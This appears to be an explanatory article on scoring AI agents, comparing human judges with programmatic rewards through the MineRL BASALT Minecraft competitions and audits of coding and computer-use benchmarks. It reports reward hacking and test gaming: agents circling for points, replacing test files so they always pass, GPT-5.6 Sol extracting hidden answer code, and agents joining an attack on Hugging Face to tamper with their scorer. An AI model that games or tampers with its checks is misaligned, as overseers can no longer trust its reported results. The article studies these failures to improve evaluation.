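# Human evaluation and programmatic reward as tests of AI agents: cost, robustness and overfitting

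## The two kinds of test and the argument for human judges

An AI agent is a system that takes a sequence of actions in an environment, such as a video game, a web browser or a code repository, to complete a task. Researchers compare agents using a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks and a procedure for scoring what each agent does. A programmatic reward is a score that code computes from the agent's behaviour or output, such as points in a game or the number of unit tests (small automatic checks on software) that a program passes. In human evaluation, people watch or inspect the agent's work and judge it against a description of the task.

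METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, notes in its *Research Update* (2025) that algorithmic tests are quick and reusable, and that nobody has to review the results by hand. But many goals are hard to express in a scoring function. METR gives the example of a program's documentation, which is ordinary prose, and no simple test case separates good documentation from bad. Two reasons to pay for human judges are that they can score work that code cannot and that their judgement may make a benchmark harder to game.

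### One task, scored by code and by people

Minecraft is a video game in which players dig up, carry and place blocks in an open landscape. In the MineRL BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022, teams built agents to do four Minecraft tasks that the organisers described in plain English. One task, proposed in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021), was to create a waterfall and take a scenic photograph of it. Minecraft has no camera, so the agent threw a snowball, and whatever it saw at that moment counted as its picture. By 2022 the escape key had replaced the snowball. Under the 2022 instructions, reprinted in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), the agent starts in the mountains with a water bucket, some cobblestone and two stone tools, and has five minutes to "build a beautiful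 waterfall" and photograph it.

A programmer scoring this task needs quantities that code can read from the game. She might count how often the agent empties its bucket, or check whether it has made a waterfall by the end of the episode. Both measures are quick to compute and treat every agent alike, but neither accounts for "beautiful" or "scenic". The count is also easy to exploit, because an agent that earns a point for every pour can stand still, repeatedly pouring out water and scooping it back up until the five minutes are over.

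Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) examined two real counts of this sort in *BEDD*, a dataset of human play and human judgements on the BASALT tasks. The number of right mouse clicks roughly tracks how many blocks a player places, and the number of movement key presses roughly tracks the distance covered. People demonstrating the waterfall task right-clicked about 20 to 40 times per episode. The researchers thought the counts were worth watching while an agent trains, but warned against training an agent to maximise them because they "can be easily exploited".

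A yes/no check resists that particular trick, but it is coarse. The agent from GoUp, the team that won in 2022, created waterfalls at closer to the rate of human players, yet Milani and colleagues found that it struggled on every other criterion the judges considered, including the choice of location and the quality of the photograph. A check only for a waterfall would have missed these weaknesses.

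In the 2022 human version of the test, a judge who had passed a short quiz on Minecraft read the task description and watched videos of two agents attempting the task from the same starting point in the same landscape. The judge first answered whether each agent created a waterfall and whether its video ended with that waterfall in view. The judge then compared the agents on which moved more efficiently, chose the better location, took the better picture and seemed more human-like. Finally, the judge said which agent was better overall, or declared a draw, and justified the answer in at least 100 characters. Judging which of two agents did the same task better is called a pairwise comparison, and it did not require anyone to define beauty.

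Some tasks don't need human judges. The organisers also supplied a task with a coded reward, in which the agent has to obtain a diamond shovel. It earns reward for each new stage in the chain of materials and tools that leads to the shovel, and 2,048 points for the shovel itself. Code can check whether the agent has the shovel at the end. The case for human judges rests on tasks like the waterfall, where what code can check is further from what the designer wants.

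### Two ways to beat a test

The agent that keeps emptying and refilling its bucket is an example of specification gaming, also known as reward hacking, which is behaviour that scores well on the test without doing what the designer intended. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines the term in much the same way. The weakness is in the scorer. An agent may find such behaviour by chance in its first training run, and it may surprise the developer.

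A developer can also get an undeserved score from agents that do nothing odd, by tuning against the test, which means using test scores to choose among versions of an agent. Suppose she has 20 equally good versions, each of which builds an acceptable waterfall in half of all landscapes, and she tries every version on ten landscapes. Any single version has only about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding on eight or more, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about two in three, assuming their results are independent. If she submits that version and reports a success rate of 80 per cent, it should still succeed on only about five of ten fresh landscapes.

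Her result is an example of overfitting to a test, which is a gain in test score that does not carry over to new tasks, new judges or the intended goal. Specification gaming describes what an agent does, whereas overfitting describes what happens to a gain in score when the test conditions change. Testing on new landscapes with the same scoring code will usually distinguish the two. The lucky version's score will drop to its true level, while the bucket-emptying agent will keep its high score because the formula rewards the same trick on any landscape. Exposing that trick requires watching the video or using a different scorer.

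Overfitting and specification gaming can also occur together. If one of the developer's 20 versions uses the bucket trick, it will probably have the best score, and she will keep it. Her choice raises the score without bringing the agent any closer to a scenic waterfall, so she has overfitted with respect to the intended goal by selecting an agent that games the specification.

### How comparisons become ratings

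A programmatic reward gives each agent a number directly. Pairwise comparisons give only a pile of verdicts, and someone has to turn these into a rating, a number for each agent that summarises how it fared against the others. The simplest standard method is the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns each agent a positive strength. If agent A has strength a and agent B has strength b, the model puts the probability that a judge prefers A at

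P(A beats B) = a / (a + b).

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. Suppose judges compare each pair of three agents, A, B and C, 30 times, with no draws. A beats B 20 times, B beats C 20 times, and A beats C 24 times. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 match these results exactly, because they give A a 4/6 probability of beating B, B a 2/3 probability of beating C, and A a 4/5 probability of beating C. Real verdicts never fit this exactly, so the fitted strengths are a compromise. The model can also predict results for pairs that no judge has compared. Without any comparisons of A with C, the other 60 verdicts would still give strengths of 4, 2 and 1, which predict that A beats C four times in five.

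Analysts usually report the logarithm of the strength. If r is the logarithm of a and s the logarithm of b, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s − r)),

so that only the difference between two ratings matters. In their proposal for the 2021 competition, Shah and colleagues put an equation of this form to another use, as an artificial judge. On a Minecraft task with a known reward, such as chopping trees, a program can compare two recordings and prefer the one with the higher reward with a probability that the equation supplies. An additional constant, β, multiplies the rewards and sets how reliable the artificial judge is. At zero it tosses a coin, and as β grows it picks the higher reward almost every time.

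The BASALT organisers rated agents with TrueSkill, a system that Microsoft researchers built for ranking players of online games. TrueSkill gives each agent a mean, which is the best estimate of its skill, and a standard deviation, which measures how uncertain that estimate is. A new agent starts with a large uncertainty, so its first few results change its rating a lot, while the rating of an agent with many comparisons hardly changes. The organisers also used the uncertainty to choose which two agents a judge should see next, favouring the pairings from which they expected to learn most. Milani and colleagues recommend TrueSkill for the BASALT tasks partly because Elo, the older system from chess, doesn't estimate uncertainty.

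Shah and colleagues report that the standard deviation for an individual submission in the 2021 competition was typically around 0.7. If two agents with that uncertainty have means 0.5 apart and their errors are independent, the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 1. The lower-rated agent then has roughly a three in ten chance of being the better one.

Adding a weak fourth agent, D, to the example shows a further limitation of ratings from comparisons. Suppose C beats D four times in five, which gives D a strength of 0.25. The table shows the logarithmic ratings, shifted in each case so that the group's average is zero.

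| Agent | Strength | Rating among A, B and C | Rating after D joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.69 | 1.21 |
| B | 2 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| C | 1 | −0.69 | −0.17 |
| D | 0.25 | – | −1.56 |

A's rating has nearly doubled although A behaves exactly as before. The verdicts determine only the gaps between agents, and the gaps between A, B and C are unchanged. The zero point depends on which agents are in the group. BASALT's published scores depend on the group's spread as well as its average. The organisers subtracted the group's average from each TrueSkill mean and divided the result by the group's standard deviation or by 1, whichever was larger, to avoid magnifying tiny differences among near-identical agents.

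Ratings from two competitions, such as 1.21 in one and 0.69 in the other, can therefore be compared only if some agent took part in both and so connects the two scales. Shah and colleagues make the same point about comparing one year of BASALT with the next. A high rating also does not mean that an agent can do the task. Three agents that all fail to produce a waterfall still receive ratings, based on how much the judges disliked each failure.

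### The argument in four premises

The argument that human evaluation is harder to game draws on both of the ways to beat a test. It can be reconstructed like this:

1. A hand-written reward departs from the designer's intention in ways that an agent or its developer can exploit.
2. A person who judges the behaviour notices the departure.
3. A human judgement costs far more than a programmatic check, so developers can consult it far less often.
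4. Fewer consultations leave less room for overfitting.

Therefore, human evaluation is harder to game than a programmatic reward.

"Game" in the conclusion has to cover both specification gaming and picking the luckiest version of an agent. Premises 1 and 2 concern specification gaming. The bucket-emptying agent fools the formula, but a judge sees the puddle. Premises 3 and 4 concern lucky picks. If a developer can afford to have only three versions scored instead of 20, the chance that at least one of them reaches eight out of ten by luck falls from about two in three to about 16 per cent. Each half of the argument could hold without the other. Human judgement would still expose the bucket trick if it were free and unlimited, but it would no longer protect against lucky picks. A programmatic test that developers could run only once would give that protection and still miss the trick.

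The BASALT organisers' papers contain parts of this argument, though they do not set it out in this form. Shah and colleagues state the first premise explicitly in their proposal, writing that there will typically be some way for an agent to achieve high reward that the designer did not intend. They trace the problem to training, where the reward function serves as the sole definition of the right behaviour in every situation, although it is only one piece of possibly flawed evidence about what the designer wants. Milani and colleagues add in *BEDD* that specifying the task fully in code would require the designer to list all potential outcomes or constraints in advance.

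They give less direct support for the idea that a person notices the departure. Looking back on the 2021 competition, Shah and colleagues report that human comparisons allowed them to keep the rules very relaxed, "since any method of solving the task would count as progress". That policy assumes that judges can tell a solved task from an imitation of one. In the proposal, the organisers were more guarded and conceded that raters may overlook things that matter or give weight to things that do not. They saw no major problem in this for a contest, where the entrants' job was to satisfy the raters, but added that in real applications somebody would have to ensure that the raters' judgements reflected real value.

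The proposal puts the cost of human evaluation at about $100 per submission, so the organisers would pay for judgements only at the end of the competition, and perhaps only for the leading entries.

The organisers' papers treat the scarcity of human judgements as a nuisance and do not say that it protects against overfitting. The proposal describes the difficulties of human evaluation as an "unavoidable evil" of working on tasks that resist formal specification. The 2021 retrospective says that one likely reason for low participation was that entrants without a reward function found it hard to judge whether a particular change to their agent was good, a difficulty that counts as an advantage under premise 4.

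## How programmatic rewards are exploited

A programmer who writes a reward function usually has a few behaviours in mind, such as doing the task well, doing it badly, or perhaps wandering off. The function may rank these correctly, but it also scores everything else the agent could do, including things the programmer never imagined, and training moves the agent towards whatever behaviour scores highest.

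The highest-scoring behaviour can be bad even if the reward tracks the goal closely in ordinary use. Suppose that, among a thousand people playing a racing game, those with the highest scores nearly always finish first. An agent in training tries a far wider range of driving than people do and keeps what scores best, so it may settle on a behaviour that no human player has ever tried. The link between score and finishing first among human players doesn't guarantee that this behaviour will also win races.

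### Two early cases

The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent playing CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the game's aim to be finishing the race quickly, but it gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress round the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim anyway, and included the game in an internal benchmark. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and drove the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

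An example with invented numbers shows why circling can earn more than finishing the race. If the course has 100 targets worth 10 points each, a boat that drives it once can earn at most 1,000 points. If each lap of the lagoon takes ten seconds and hits three targets, a circling boat earns 3 points a second and passes 1,000 points after about five and a half minutes.

DeepMind (2020) treats the points as a shaping reward, which is a reward for intermediate steps that makes a distant goal easier to learn. Shaping can change which behaviour is best unless the reward is "potential-based". A potential-based reward gives each state s a value Φ(s), such as the distance covered along the course, and pays the agent the change in that value as it moves from s to s′:

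F(s, s′) = Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

(If later rewards count for less than earlier ones, a discount factor multiplies the first term.) A boat that circles back to where it started earns nothing from this formula, because its losses on the way back cancel its gains on the way out. This removes the reward for circling in the lagoon, but the designer still has to write a final reward that captures what she wants.

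A benchmark can also give a respectable score to an agent that has learned nothing about the task. In their BASALT proposal, Shah and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Kostrikov and colleagues on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot often used to test methods of learning from demonstrations. The experiment used one such method, GAIL, which trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the agent's behaviour from an expert's, and rewards the agent for being hard to tell apart. The experimenters started the discriminator at a constant value, so the agent received the same reward, log 2 or about 0.69, at every step whatever it did.

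With a constant reward of 0.69 per step, the agent can increase its total reward only by making the episode last longer, which in Hopper means not falling over. The agent had no information about what the expert did, but it scored about 1,000 points on the benchmark, roughly a third of expert performance, because survival correlates with the benchmark's reward. Shah and colleagues add that agents driven purely by curiosity tend to score well on many Atari games, where a player who makes the wrong moves gets stuck or dies. They chose Minecraft partly because an open world provides less information about the intended goal.

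### Tests that accept bad work

The programs that score agents on writing code or operating a computer are now far more elaborate than a game's points counter. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) audited ten widely used agent benchmarks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. In seven, a positive result did not reliably mean that the agent had completed the task. Seven of the ten also had faulty tasks, such as tasks with shortcuts that let an agent succeed without the ability under test, or tasks that no agent could complete.

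One clear example is τ-bench, which tests agents on customer requests to an airline or a shop. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse them. For these requests, the scorer checks only whether the database is unchanged at the end. An agent that returns only empty responses passes 38 per cent of the airline tasks, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model passes 35 per cent. The check makes sense only for an agent that is trying to help the customer, and the benchmark's designers had apparently not considered one that does nothing.

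KernelBench asks agents to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, and compares their output with that of a correct program on random inputs. These inputs varied in value but not in shape or memory layout, so kernels that would fail on other shapes could pass. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated scores by 31 percentage points. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of software jobs, the agent could replace the test files with tests that always pass and score 100 per cent without completing any jobs.

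The τ-bench and SWE-Lancer results show that an agent could exploit the tests, but not that any published score came from doing so. The KernelBench estimate, by contrast, comes from re-examining kernels that an AI system had produced. Zhu and colleagues also cite earlier work on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects, in which agents passed 5.2 per cent of the tasks without a correct solution. They report that 24 per cent of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong as a result. A small error in the tests can easily reorder the leading agents when their scores are within a few points of each other.

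Tests of the final result also don't measure how the agent got there. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, examined 1,136 runs in which coding agents had passed SWE-bench Verified tasks. They classed 10.7 per cent as "lucky passes", in which the agent had, for example, retried blindly or skipped checking its work. The share ranged from 0.5 to 23.2 per cent across eight models. The code from these runs may be good, and a user who only needs a bug fixed may not care how many attempts it took, but a user whose agent works where mistakes are hard to undo probably does. A passing test also doesn't show whether a project's maintainers would accept the code.

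### The disputed score of GPT-5.6 Sol

The most capable models now exploit scorers during ordinary testing. In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on a suite of software tasks. METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. It detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

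METR reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats the runs in which it detected cheating.

| Runs with detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
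| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheats as failures may understate what a model can do honestly, while counting them as successes may overstate it. Excluding the runs removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It instead used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on software and research tasks.

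Cheating inflated the score and also hid whether the model could have solved the problem without the shortcut. A better scoring formula can't recover that information from the same run. METR also had to decide which strategies were out of bounds, because the scoring code didn't define them. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response.

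In July 2026, OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR and Redwood Research, reports that the most common reason the agents gave for joining, in their reasoning, was to learn how their evaluation's scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it.

### Tests that reject good work

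A programmatic test can also be wrong without being exploited, by failing an agent that did what the task asked. OSWorld tests agents on everyday computer use, and many of its checks look for particular elements on live web pages. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to the websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome browser section. This made a leading open-source agent's score in that section 28 percentage points too low.

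The larger case is SWE-bench Verified, where each problem gives an agent a description of a bug and the project's code from before a person fixed it. Hidden tests, mostly written to accompany the human fix, then check the agent's version. OpenAI built the Verified set in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 problems, three to a problem, and keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138.

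In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required details of the solution that the description did not mention. For instance, one set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, a name the human programmer happened to choose, so an agent that fixes the fault without creating a function of that name fails. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests cover all three faults that the original fix dealt with.

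The 59.4 per cent applies only to OpenAI's sample, where it amounts to 82 problems, or about 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI chose the sample from tasks that a strong model often failed, where unfair tests were most likely to turn up. Tests that are too lenient were hard to find this way, since a problem with a lenient test would usually count as solved and be left out.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too later in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer inspection. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks to be broken, while a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent are broken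 overall. Most categories of fault involve unfair tests or misleading instructions, but the audit also found tests that let incomplete work pass, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark.

The best models' score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 per cent to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, only about 512 are sound, but a score of 80.3 per cent means 587 passes. At least 75 of those passes, about one in eight, must then come from broken tasks. Models may have passed these tasks because the tests were lenient, because they guessed an unstated requirement correctly, or because they had seen the original solution.

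### Choosing versions by the test score

The developer can also raise a programmatic score herself. She writes the agent's prompts, selects its training data, and sets hyperparameters such as how quickly its network changes during training. If she makes these choices by checking which option does best on the test, she is tuning against it, as she did when she picked the luckiest of her 20 waterfall agents. Information about the test then reaches the agent through her choices, even if the agent never sees a test question.

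Ethan Perez, Douwe Kiela and Kyunghyun Cho studied a related problem in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021). Researchers were reporting that language models could learn a task from a few examples, but many of them had used a much larger set of labelled examples to choose the prompt and the hyperparameters. Perez, Kiela and Cho made these choices with the few examples alone. The two standard selection methods they tried did only slightly better than choosing at random, and much worse than choosing with the larger set. They concluded that earlier work had significantly overestimated what the models could learn from a few examples. This inflation did not have to come from luck, because the extra examples had helped produce results that were credited entirely to the model.

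SWE-bench, a test of coding agents, takes its problems from public software projects that many model developers use as training data, so a model can learn the answers without anyone intending it. To check for this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over as many as 15 turns per problem. For some of the tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement. Because GPT-5 could see the answers and might have revealed them in its questions, OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

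This kind of exposure helps a model pass unfair tests. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter called edit_only, which the description doesn't clearly call for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had introduced such a parameter at around that time. A programmer who had never seen the release notes would probably have failed, even with a good solution. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training. It did not estimate how much this inflated scores, and its experiment cannot distinguish a developer who picked data to raise the score from one who trained on public code without that aim.

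The usual precaution is to make choices on one set of tasks and report results on another. Sahoo and colleagues set the weights of their measure of coding agents' working habits using 278 runs on ten tasks, then froze the weights and excluded those runs from the main analysis. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) have released only 150 of the 1,490 tasks in Agents' Last Exam, their benchmark of professional computer work, and plan to rotate tasks between the public and private sets. Keeping tasks private makes it harder to train on the answers, but a developer who receives a score after every attempt can still use the scores to choose among versions of an agent.

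### The case for scoring by code

Despite these failures, programmatic scoring has a strong defence, partly because researchers were able to find the failures. Zhu and colleagues could read τ-bench's scoring rules and work out how many tasks an agent would pass by doing nothing. They could also rejudge an earlier system's kernels by a stricter standard. METR could calculate three time horizons from one set of runs. Given the same output and conditions, a well-built scorer returns the same result every time, as soon as the run ends. Shah and colleagues conceded that human judgements are not repeatable in this way, because people will not always agree on the same pair of videos, but they expected a repeat of the whole evaluation to give similar results.

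A flaw in code also needs fixing only once, whereas correcting a blind spot in human judges means retraining each of them and later training their replacements. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. For one type of attack, its scorer looked for a certain command in the database's log without checking whether the database had executed it, which inflated performance by 32.5 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues corrected this, along with a shortcut that let agents pass a different test without carrying out the attack. Together the repairs reduced the overestimate by 33 points, and everyone who runs the revised benchmark gets both.

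The scorers people have written so far have had exploitable flaws. A particular flaw need not be permanent, but somebody has to find it before it can be fixed. Three engineers checked every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release, and serious faults remained. SWE-Bench Pro was supposed to be an improvement. Scoring by code saves the cost of judging every new agent, but building and checking a good scorer still takes a lot of skilled human labour.

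OpenAI expects AI models to make these checks cheaper, since they can inspect tests and past attempts in far greater depth than was practical before. Its audit of SWE-Bench Pro gives some support to this, as the engineers' labels overlapped with the AI-assisted review's in 74 per cent of the cases the review had flagged. The two differed most on lenient tests, which let bad work pass. The AI-assisted review labelled these as the main fault in 4.1 per cent of the benchmark, less than half the engineers' figure, so the cheaper audit was weakest on the fault that benefits an agent most.

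Benchmark designers can also make exploitation harder by choosing tasks that code can check, but this changes what they measure. Sun and colleagues wanted to score professional work without human judges, and in their guidelines they reject the task "Design an RPG game with monsters" because it has no objective target. They prefer a task in which the agent reproduces an existing game, so that a program can compare the maps, characters and events with the original. This task is much harder to game, but it tests whether the agent can copy a game rather than design one.

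METR has acknowledged a similar limitation in its time-horizon tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticizes METR using its own statement that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended and to reduce the need for sensible value judgements. In November 2026, METR published results that included more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task asked AI models to design new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful, even though models were still improving rapidly on tasks that code can check.

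## A benchmark without a reward function: the BASALT competitions

BASALT stands for Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks. Its organisers held both competitions at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Entrants received task descriptions and recordings of people doing each task, but no reward function. Human judges decided the ranking.

### Four tasks and no score

The waterfall was one of four tasks. The table gives the 2022 versions, which Milani and colleagues reprint in their retrospective on that year's competition.

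| Task | Start | What the agent has to do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | Plains | Find a cave without digging down from the surface, and end the episode inside it | 3 minutes |
| Make a waterfall | Mountains | Build a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it | 5 minutes |
| Build an animal pen | Village | Fence in at least two animals of one kind next to a house, with a gate, without harming the village | 5 minutes |
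| Build a house | Village | Build a house in the village's style without harming the village, then turn slowly to show it | 12 minutes |

Code could check some of these conditions, such as whether the pen has a gate, but others are much harder to specify. For example, the house has to stand in an appropriate place and match the style of the village, and the organisers preferred it to differ slightly from the houses already there.

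Shah and colleagues left a reward function out of the benchmark because, as they explain in their 2021 proposal, designers outside games usually have no reliable one. They imagine a user who asks an AI assistant to buy a diamond necklace without realising that she will then be unable to pay her rent. A good assistant would point this out first, but nobody can list in advance every situation when it should hesitate. The organisers wanted entrants to work on methods that use other evidence, such as demonstrations or choices between two attempts, to learn what people want.

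Entrants could still write a reward function. The main restriction was that they could not take extra information from the Minecraft program, even during training. For example, the program stores whether the agent is in a village, and a developer could use that to reward the agent for staying there. The organisers banned this because real applications rarely come with a perfect simulator. Entrants who wanted a coded reward had to compute it from what the agent could observe, mainly the image on the screen.

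### From videos to a ranking

Minecraft generates each world from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same world. The organisers tested agents on seeds they had kept out of training, so memorising the way to a particular cave would not help an agent. Both videos in a comparison came from the same seed, so neither agent could win by starting closer to a cave.

Each agent received a separate TrueSkill rating for each task, based on the judges' verdicts. The organisers normalised the ratings within each task before averaging them, because a task with widely spread ratings would otherwise dominate the average.

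Before awarding prizes, Shah and colleagues read the leading teams' training code and ran it again, allowing up to four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback. They then checked that the retrained agent behaved like the submitted one. Without this step, a team could train its agent on forbidden data and submit different training code that followed the rules. The check could disqualify an entry but not change its score, and it disqualified nobody in 2021. Because it tests only whether teams broke the rules, an agent that had learned to fool the judges within the rules would pass.

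### 2021: three leaders too close to separate

The first competition drew about 300 registered participants and 271 submissions, and ten teams entered all four tasks. The organisers needed thousands of comparisons to get a reasonably stable ranking. Milani and colleagues report that 80 per cent of the 2021 answers were draws, which did little to distinguish the agents.

These are the scores of the top four teams and of the organisers' baseline, an agent trained simply to copy the recorded human actions:

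| Task | KAIROS | Obsidian | NotYourRL | mina | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | 0.80 | −0.26 |
| Waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.71 | −0.43 |
| Pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| House | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.18 | −0.12 |
| Average of the four | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.05 | −0.21 |

Shah and colleagues thought a second evaluation could plausibly have ranked the top three differently. A rough calculation supports them. If each of a team's four ratings has a standard deviation of about 0.7 and the errors are independent, the gap between two teams' averages has a standard deviation of about 0.5. KAIROS led NotYourRL by only 0.12, so there is roughly a 40 per cent chance that NotYourRL was the better team.

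KAIROS also owed its first place to one task and to a detail of the scoring. The 11 agents' scores for the house all lie within 0.30 of one another, because none of them made much progress and the judges could hardly tell them apart. The plan in the proposal was to divide the ratings on each task by their spread, so that every task had the same spread. This would have magnified the differences between the houses about elevenfold, so the organisers never divided by less than 1. The change was sensible, since those differences were probably noise, but on the published scores the original plan would have put Obsidian first and KAIROS fourth.

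The organisers also planned a public leaderboard to help entrants learn, before the deadline, how judges would rate their work. Under the proposal, every team that submitted a second agent had to compare some of the other teams' agents, and any Minecraft player could join in. The leaderboard never collected enough comparisons to be reliable, and its ranking was completely different from the final one. Shah and colleagues recommended that future organisers either make such a leaderboard accurate or remove it.

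An entrant who chose between versions of an agent by their rank on that leaderboard would have been selecting mostly for luck. Teams had no access to the final judges until the competition ended, so they could not tune against them, but they also could not confirm a real improvement. MineRL Diamond, a sister competition with a coded reward, had about 450 participants and 1,190 submissions, or 2.6 per participant, compared with 0.9 for BASALT. BASALT's lack of a coded reward may explain part of this difference. Shah and colleagues also blame a submission system that was difficult to use and the difficulty of even the easiest tasks.

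NotYourRL tried to supply the missing reward signal by training a model to predict which of two clips a judge would prefer. The team ran out of time to collect human choices, so it labelled the clips by rule, preferring human play to the agent's play, the agent's play to random play, and later clips to earlier ones. The model picked the preferred clip more than 80 per cent of the time on every task, but training an agent on its predictions brought no visible improvement, and the team left that agent out of its final entry. The labels were probably too easy to predict, since a model can tell expert play from random play without learning what makes a waterfall scenic.

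### 2022: crowd workers and expert players

In 2022 the organisers gave entrants a better starting point: VPT, a model OpenAI had trained on videos of people playing Minecraft. It could already walk around and explore, and entrants could adapt it to the four tasks. Submissions rose to 504, which Milani and colleagues attribute partly to the introductory diamond-shovel task with its coded reward.

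The organisers also replaced their small pool of contractors with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short jobs. Each worker needed more than 10,000 accepted jobs and an acceptance rate above 99 per cent, and had to pass the Minecraft quiz. The organisers still discarded 417 answers, about 12 per cent of the total, mostly because the written justifications contained duplicated or irrelevant text. That left 3,049 valid comparisons from 65 workers. The most active worker supplied about a tenth of them, so no one person's preferences could decide the result.

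Draws fell to 28 per cent for the cave, 31 per cent for the waterfall and 44 per cent for both the pen and the house. Milani and colleagues saw this as a good sign for their method but warned that the change of judges might explain it. The agents had changed too. The 2022 comparisons included two human experts and an agent that pressed keys at random, and judges will seldom call a draw between an expert and a random agent.

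GoUp won with an average score of 0.73, and UniTeam came second with 0.13. The text of the retrospective gives GoUp 2.09, but its own table and the later *BEDD* paper both give 0.73. The two human experts, both members of the organising team, played in the same worlds and scored 2.17 and 2.43. The random agent scored −1.35. The judges rated both humans clearly above every agent on every task.

### A house built by script

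GoUp's programmers split each task into parts that needed machine learning and parts they could write as ordinary code. They adapted VPT to move the agent and used thousands of hand-labelled images to train classifiers to recognise caves, animals, mountain tops and flat ground. For the house, they wrote fixed sequences of actions for putting up pillars, walls and doors. The agent used the screen image to line itself up and identify which stage it had reached, then ran the next sequence. It scored 1.11 on the house, while the next best team scored 0.04.

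KAIROS had won in 2021 with a similar mixture. It trained a classifier on about 82,000 labelled images and wrote a rule that ended the episode by throwing the snowball whenever the classifier was confident that the agent was in a cave. In a separate round of comparisons, judges also chose the KAIROS agent as the most human-like, despite its hand-written parts.

Neither team cheated. The task was to build a house, and judges preferred the one GoUp's agent built to the other agents' attempts. But the organisers ran the competition to encourage research on learning from human feedback, and a script for building walls contributes little to that. The judges saw only videos, and nobody asked them to consider how an agent had come to act as it did, so human evaluation measured the behaviour specified in the task but not the agent's contribution to that research.

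The organisers had hoped that scoring four different tasks would discourage hand-written solutions. They could have banned such solutions, as MineRL Diamond did when it restricted entrants' methods to stop them from building in knowledge of the game. According to Milani and colleagues, organisers who set such rules have to check compliance and repeatedly explain what is allowed. The BASALT organisers avoided most of this work by relaxing the rules, and entrants asked hardly any questions about them in 2021.

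The organisers concede in the 2022 retrospective that competitors can usually place high on a leaderboard without meaningfully following a competition's intent. To address this, they awarded separate research prizes. Each adviser to the competition read the teams' descriptions of their methods, watched their agents and picked one team. The advisers chose UniTeam, KABasalt and KAIROS. Since 2021, KAIROS had switched to a method that learns a reward from human comparisons, which was the kind of change the organisers had hoped to see. KAIROS came ninth of the 11 ranked teams and KABasalt came last, both scoring slightly below the organisers' baseline.

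GoUp's scripts also overfit in one of the senses defined earlier, because a routine for building a house would help little with a fifth task. Testing on unseen seeds can't reveal this, because a new seed changes the landscape but not the task, so a script written for that task may keep working.

### Pleasing the judges

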